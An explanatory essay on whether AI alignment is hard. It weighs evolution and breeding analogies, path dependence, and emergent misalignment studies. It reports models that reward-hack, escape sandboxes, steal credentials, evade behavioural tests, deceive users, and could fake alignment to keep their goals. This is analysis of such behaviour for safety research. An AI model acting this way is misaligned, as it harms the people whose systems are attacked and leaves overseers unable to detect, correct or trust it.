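Pessimists often cite evolution as a warning about training, because it selected humans for leaving descendants and they still invented birth control. Soares accordingly gave little weight to the good behaviour of present AI systems. In his quick takes, he compared relying on it to training squirrels to reproduce and being reassured that they had not invented birth control. Squirrels aren't clever enough to invent it, so their failure to do so is no evidence of what cleverer squirrels would want. He added that humans who use birth control know perfectly well what spreads their genes, but care about something else.

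Pope answered that no such conclusion follows, because evolution and machine learning are different processes and evolution's results depend on details that machine learning lacks. He thought that drawing conclusions about one from the other was only slightly less absurd than drawing conclusions about cheesy humour from dairy products. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, he discusses the related example of ice cream. There was none in the environment where humans evolved, so evolution could not penalise a desire for it. Trainers, by contrast, can penalise an AI for doing things it isn't supposed to do. This is a real difference, but trainers have to anticipate the unwanted behaviour first. They also can't safely give an AI a real chance to seize power to see whether it takes it.

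Evolution has encouraging examples too. In the thread under Soares's quick takes, someone asked what theoretical argument would convince a sceptic that one thing cares about another. The sceptic answered that animals will care about their offspring when there are too many ways to help them for simple rules to cover, because otherwise their genes would spread less. Another participant asked why the sceptic would not accept the same argument about AI systems and the behaviour that training selects. The sceptic replied that evolutionary pressure on parents is ongoing, while an AI can change its situation and the pressures on it.

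Before the dialogue, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that natural selection is a fairly weak analogy for training, because people can deliberately shape training, and that animal breeding would be a better one. He thought that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thought, it might not break down until far beyond current human abilities. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* later revived the comparison in reply to Soares and Yudkowsky's book, arguing that breeders choose their animals' surroundings much as developers choose a model's training data.

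A MIRI staff member, speaking personally, objected that selection affects only what the selector can detect. Tigers are bright orange because their prey cannot easily tell orange from green and would never guess how visible a tiger is to a human. The staff member added that dog breeders start with an animal whose basic nature is already fixed, and they still ended up with pugs that have trouble breathing. Davis replied that gradient descent gives people more control than breeding because they can specify billions of examples of the desired output, while nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English.

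Davis also questioned whether training is path dependent, as the pessimists suppose. In their book, Soares and Yudkowsky suggest that an AI's preferences might be so chaotic that training it twice would give different results. Davis cited Draxler and colleagues (2018), who found continuous low-error paths between networks from different training runs. He also cited Moschella and colleagues (2022), who found that models trained on different data can form representations so similar that one model can use another's without further training.

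These findings make it less likely that small accidents of training determine what a network becomes. They don't show that the usual result is good, and Davis doesn't say that they do. Every training run could produce nearly the same values, and those values could still differ from ours, because training on a dataset doesn't form a mind the way evolution and childhood formed ours.

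## Whether human data and deliberate training can produce aligned minds

Soares and Fernandez agreed that alignment by default was very unlikely, but the leading developers actively try to align their models. They first train a language model to predict a huge quantity of human text. They then turn it into a helpful assistant by showing it examples of good answers and using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Fernandez's remaining hope rested on this deliberate training.

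### Why human text might help

The commenter who summarised the log suggested that the optimism might come from the effects of training on language, which seems to produce systems that use human concepts and patterns of thought. There are many ways to get something done, but fewer of them are open to such systems. Carlsmith, who by then worked at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, made a similar point in a talk in December 2025. Natural selection worked on animals that had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not come to want fitness itself. A language model already has concepts such as honesty and kindness when developers begin to shape its behaviour, so training can build motives out of them.

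Pope and Belrose also have an argument about timing, which Pope set out in a comment under *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. He wrote that human values are easy for a network to learn and to "hook up to decision making", so as systems become more capable, we should get one that is aligned before we get one that could destroy civilisation by itself. In terms of the counting argument, he is claiming that a model already able to predict human wishes needs very few more bits to act on them. But even if the first capable systems are aligned, developers keep training their systems, and later training could change their values.

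One speaker in the log asks whether the difference disappears if someone does something "autogpt-ish", meaning they run a language model in a loop so that it acts as an agent. A commenter thinks this needs separate analysis, but guesses that a model that never thinks of killing people is less likely to produce plans that kill them.

### Knowing and caring

Soares thought the essay's passage on values conflated the claim that an AI will be able to work out what humans want with the claim that it will care. He said nobody had ever disputed the first, and he called the second "the hard bit". Pope answered that he had been arguing about what a network will base its decisions on, so he was making the second claim too. They disagree about how much extra work it takes to get from an AI that understands what humans want to one that cares.

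In *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, Rutt interviewed Soares about his 2025 book, and Soares compared superhuman AI to a genie. Some people worry that someone will wish for an end to cancer and the genie will kill everyone, since that would end cancer. Soares said he would love to have the problem of who should make the wishes and what to wish for. He expects a genie that understands the wish but builds a farm of strange, lobotomised humans instead, because that is what it wanted to do.

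While discussing feedback, Soares described an AI that thinks like John von Neumann, notices that it is not human and stops to examine its motives. The example shows how the same thing could happen to a system built from human data. People can rate an AI's individual actions, but they may give much less feedback on each decision once AIs make large plans. He thought that the more abstract the feedback became, the less it would tie the AI's motives to what the trainers had hoped for.

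The von Neumann example assumes that training copies the thinking and leaves out the motives. But a record of von Neumann's thoughts would be full of his ambitions and loyalties. If an AI uses his methods because training rewarded the imitation, it might act on his loyalties for the same reason. Soares could reply that von Neumann was loyal to people because he was one of them, and that an AI that knows it isn't a person might not feel bound in the same way. To settle this, we would have to know how a trained model's motives carry over to situations its training never covered.

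### Do separate training runs end up alike?

The reader of the dialogue who suggested training many models said that radically different behaviour among them would mean there are many ways to do well in training, while similar behaviour would mean there are few.

Four years earlier, McCoy, Min and Linzen had already run a version of this test in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples.) The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On new examples like those in the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

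McCoy and colleagues then tried sentences on which a shortcut fails. A model that checks only whether two sentences share the same words will infer from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. On examples like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%. They thought accuracy probably varied because such a network is equally likely to reach any of many different solutions, so the one a run reaches depends on chance. They suggested that stronger inductive biases or more varied training data would make the results more consistent.

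This supports Soares's view that good performance in training leaves a lot undecided. But another of their results shows a limit of the proposed test. A model should not infer from "The senators were helped by the managers" that the senators helped the managers. The 100 models each got between 0% and 4% of such sentences right, so they all generalised in nearly the same wrong way. Similar agreement among AI systems about values would not be reassuring if the values were bad.

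BERT is tiny by current standards, and size seems to matter. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models whose training began from different random numbers. They measured how far apart two models' predictions were with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the two models give to x as the next piece of text, and D is zero when they agree completely. Early in training, the models' predictions rapidly became more alike, then diverged, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did. The models also agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones. This suggests that chance matters less in large models, but only for their predictions. Two models could make the same predictions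 about text and still behave differently after developers turn them into agents.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to values. They took three models that had only learned to predict text and trained them on survey questions that two groups, such as supporters of two political parties, mostly answer differently. They varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. When the models answered directly, they exaggerated any imbalance in the data. The leaning carried over, more weakly, to questions outside the training data. Smaller models also picked it up when trained on the first models' outputs from tasks that contained no opinion questions.

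The order of training mattered as well. Liu and colleagues used DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO, which compares the rewards of several of the model's own answers. DPO followed by GRPO exaggerated the imbalance least, while the reverse order exaggerated it strongly. A second round of training on example answers could return any of the starting models to an even balance, but DPO on balanced data did little to undo the earlier training. This fits the log's heading about path dependence, but developers choose the order of these steps, so they can control this kind of path dependence better than the chance differences between the BERT models. Answers to multiple-choice surveys are also very different from an agent's goals.

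### How bad behaviour spreads

Training a model to do one bad thing can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers each contained an unexplained security flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, up from 0% before. Some of these answers praised Nazi ideology or asserted that AI should enslave humans. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

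In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not behave this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for flaws, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. They also found the effect in a model that had never had any assistant training, so it doesn't require such training.

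Both sides can use this result. The model seems to have learned, presumably from human text, an idea of bad character that links many bad traits, so training on one brings out the rest. That supports the claim that training works through human concepts, and training on good conduct might spread just as widely. On the other hand, GPT-4o had the concept of good behaviour, and a few thousand examples were enough to stop it from behaving well. For Pope's argument to work, good values must be easy to connect to decisions and must also stay connected to them.

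*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, which gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions at rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. These percentages need some caution, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that such rates shift substantially when different judges score identical answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) comes close to the reader's proposed test. The researchers varied the schedule of one narrow fine-tuning, hoping to reach a solution that fitted the data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects.

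These experiments used deliberately bad data, but ordinary training can also go wrong through reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by cheating. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's real training environments that they knew it could cheat. They wanted to see what a normal training run might produce if nobody worked to prevent cheating. In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It attacked one target that it had described as real. The version they started from never made an unauthorised attack.

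Yet the model appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader or a chance to earn reward by misbehaving, and Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. This model learned to pursue the score, which counts against the hope that rewarding AI systems for doing what people want will make them care about what people want. Soares expected this kind of motive, which matches people's wishes only under the conditions of training. The result also fits shard theory surprisingly well, since reward built up an influence that a particular situation triggers. The model looks much less like a mind that pursues one alien goal in every situation.

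*Shallow Beliefs* (2026), another study of reward hacking, comes closest to testing the gap between knowing and caring. One known way to keep misalignment from spreading when a model learns to cheat is to tell it during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as a bad character. In the study, models trained this way behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. The researchers then tried to get the same result by using synthetic documents to teach the model that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model expressed this belief much more often than before, even in debates and under hostile questioning, but the misalignment still spread. So what a model will argue for can have little effect on how training changes its behaviour. However, the study tested a belief about cheating, not whether a model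 cares about people.

### How much does strangeness matter?

Carlsmith thinks it's plausible that AI systems will have alien motives, but he doesn't think disaster follows from that alone. In his view, calling a mind alien mostly means that it will behave strangely on some unfamiliar inputs. Image classifiers are alien in this sense. They handle most new pictures well but make mistakes on doctored ones that a human wouldn't. For a catastrophe, an AI has to behave strangely on the inputs that matter, specifically by seizing power.

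He also thinks an AI's values don't have to be exactly right. They would have to be if people were building an all-powerful ruler, but he wants people to build assistants that follow instructions safely and let people correct them. He knows of no good argument that slightly wrong values would ruin such an assistant. We can usually deal safely with someone whose idea of honesty differs a little from ours.

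A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that image classifiers only learn, while a very capable AI may also search through an enormous number of options. Such a search could find the rare cases in which learned behaviour fails. Carlsmith agreed this was a reason to worry. He hopes an AI can simply refuse certain actions, as an honest person refuses to tell a lie even if it would prevent five later ones. But he accepts that a system pursuing long-term results might find a way around any prohibitions its makers thought of.

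He also complained that some pessimists count every failure of alignment as evidence and ignore the successes. If alien motives naturally lead to scheming, he would expect some capable model to have reasoned by now that its ideal world is worthless to humans and that it should therefore take over, but he had not seen this happen. He suggested that models may be human-like by default because developers draw the assistant's character out of human writing. On this view, a model trained on insecure code behaves like the sort of person who would write it. Carlsmith does not find this entirely reassuring, since a mind with a human-like psychology might react badly to an AI's very abnormal situation.

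Hubinger gives a reason the successes may be weak evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from late 2025, he writes that most current models are pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus and a median human would reach on reflection, he would probably pick Claude's. But people can still read what these models do and judge whether it is bad. He expects alignment to become hard when models' work is too complex to check, or when a model learns to hide its motives.

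In early 2024 he estimated the chance of catastrophe from three sources. He gave 5–10% to models that become misaligned just from learning to predict more text, and has since lowered this to 1–5% because such models have remained predictors. He gave 10–15% to reinforcement learning that brings out a bad character. This has happened, but he considers the cases so far easy because the models wrote their bad reasoning where people could read it. A more capable model could imitate a real superintelligence instead of fictional villains, and it might conceal far more.

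Hubinger's largest estimate, 20–25%, was for training on tasks that take a long time in the real world, such as running a company. Money and influence help with almost any such task, so training on enough of them could produce an agent that seeks power for goals of its own. The agent would have a reason to behave well in training so that nobody changed those goals, and its rewards would then stop correcting them. Human text offers the least protection here, because this much further training might replace the characters that the model learned from it. In late 2025, he thought that developers had done little training of this kind but were clearly moving towards it.

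Misalignment soon became harder to spot. In September 2026, after Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Hubinger also worked on the study of the cheating model. Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from normal behavioural tests that this model was misaligned. This weakens Carlsmith's argument, which relies on what nobody has seen, because tests that miss this kind of behaviour could also miss a hidden plan.

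The researcher davidad takes a more hopeful position in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a 2026 conversation with a sceptical partner. A natural abstraction is roughly a concept that very different learners would all discover because the world makes it useful. Davidad argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models began to grasp such a concept of goodness. His partner thinks that no human or machine has found one, and that models give contradictory moral answers depending on how people ask.

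Davidad compares the models to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in an exam. That answers the objection about contradictions, but he also accepts that models often try to deceive their users, so even if he is right about what they understand, they don't reliably act on it. His evidence is hard for others to assess because he regained his confidence partly by talking to language models about goodness. His partner thinks models tend to amplify a person's own ideas, and davidad grants that his story should make some people suspicious.

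### Many hurdles

A short calculation shows how Soares can expect humanity to trip over one of many hurdles without thinking that alignment is all that hard. If H₁ to Hₙ stand for success at each hurdle, the chance of getting over all of them is

P(all) = P(H₁) × P(H₂ | H₁) × … × P(Hₙ | H₁, …, Hₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the chance of success at one hurdle given success at all the earlier ones. If there are ten hurdles and humanity has a 90% chance at each, its chance of clearing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it would probably fail overall.

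Soares has described several hurdles, though he did not list ten or assign probabilities. Researchers have to learn how to align AI before someone else builds a dangerous system, and their theory has to work the first time it matters. In the interview with Rutt, he added that someone has to find out how to make a mind care about any chosen goal at all and how to make one that does not resist correction.

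The calculation assumes that success at one hurdle does not affect the chance at the next, which is doubtful. Suppose the developers are equally likely to be careful, with a 99% chance of clearing each hurdle, or careless, with an 81% chance. The average for each hurdle is still 90%, but the chance of clearing all ten rises to about 51%. If all we know is that each hurdle has a 90% chance, the overall figure could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. Success might also make later hurdles easier. Hubinger, for example, wants to use aligned models to help with the remaining research. But in a race, developers who spend time on one problem might have to rush the next.

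*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Yudkowsky, argues that people grow modern AI rather than craft it, so nobody can find and correct the line of code behind a bad motive. Soares told Rutt that goodness is a narrow target and that a mind that never steers towards it won't come close. Developers do try to steer AI towards it, so his argument depends on their efforts failing to shape the system's motives.

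Soares and Yudkowsky want an international treaty to ban the race to superintelligence. One can support this and still think alignment is not that hard, because Soares believes people could solve it if they had time to experiment. If more time raised the chance of clearing each of ten independent hurdles from 90% to 99%, the chance of clearing them all would rise from about 35% to about 90%. Rutt tentatively thinks the proposed treaty is a mistake, and getting rival governments to keep it would be another hurdle.
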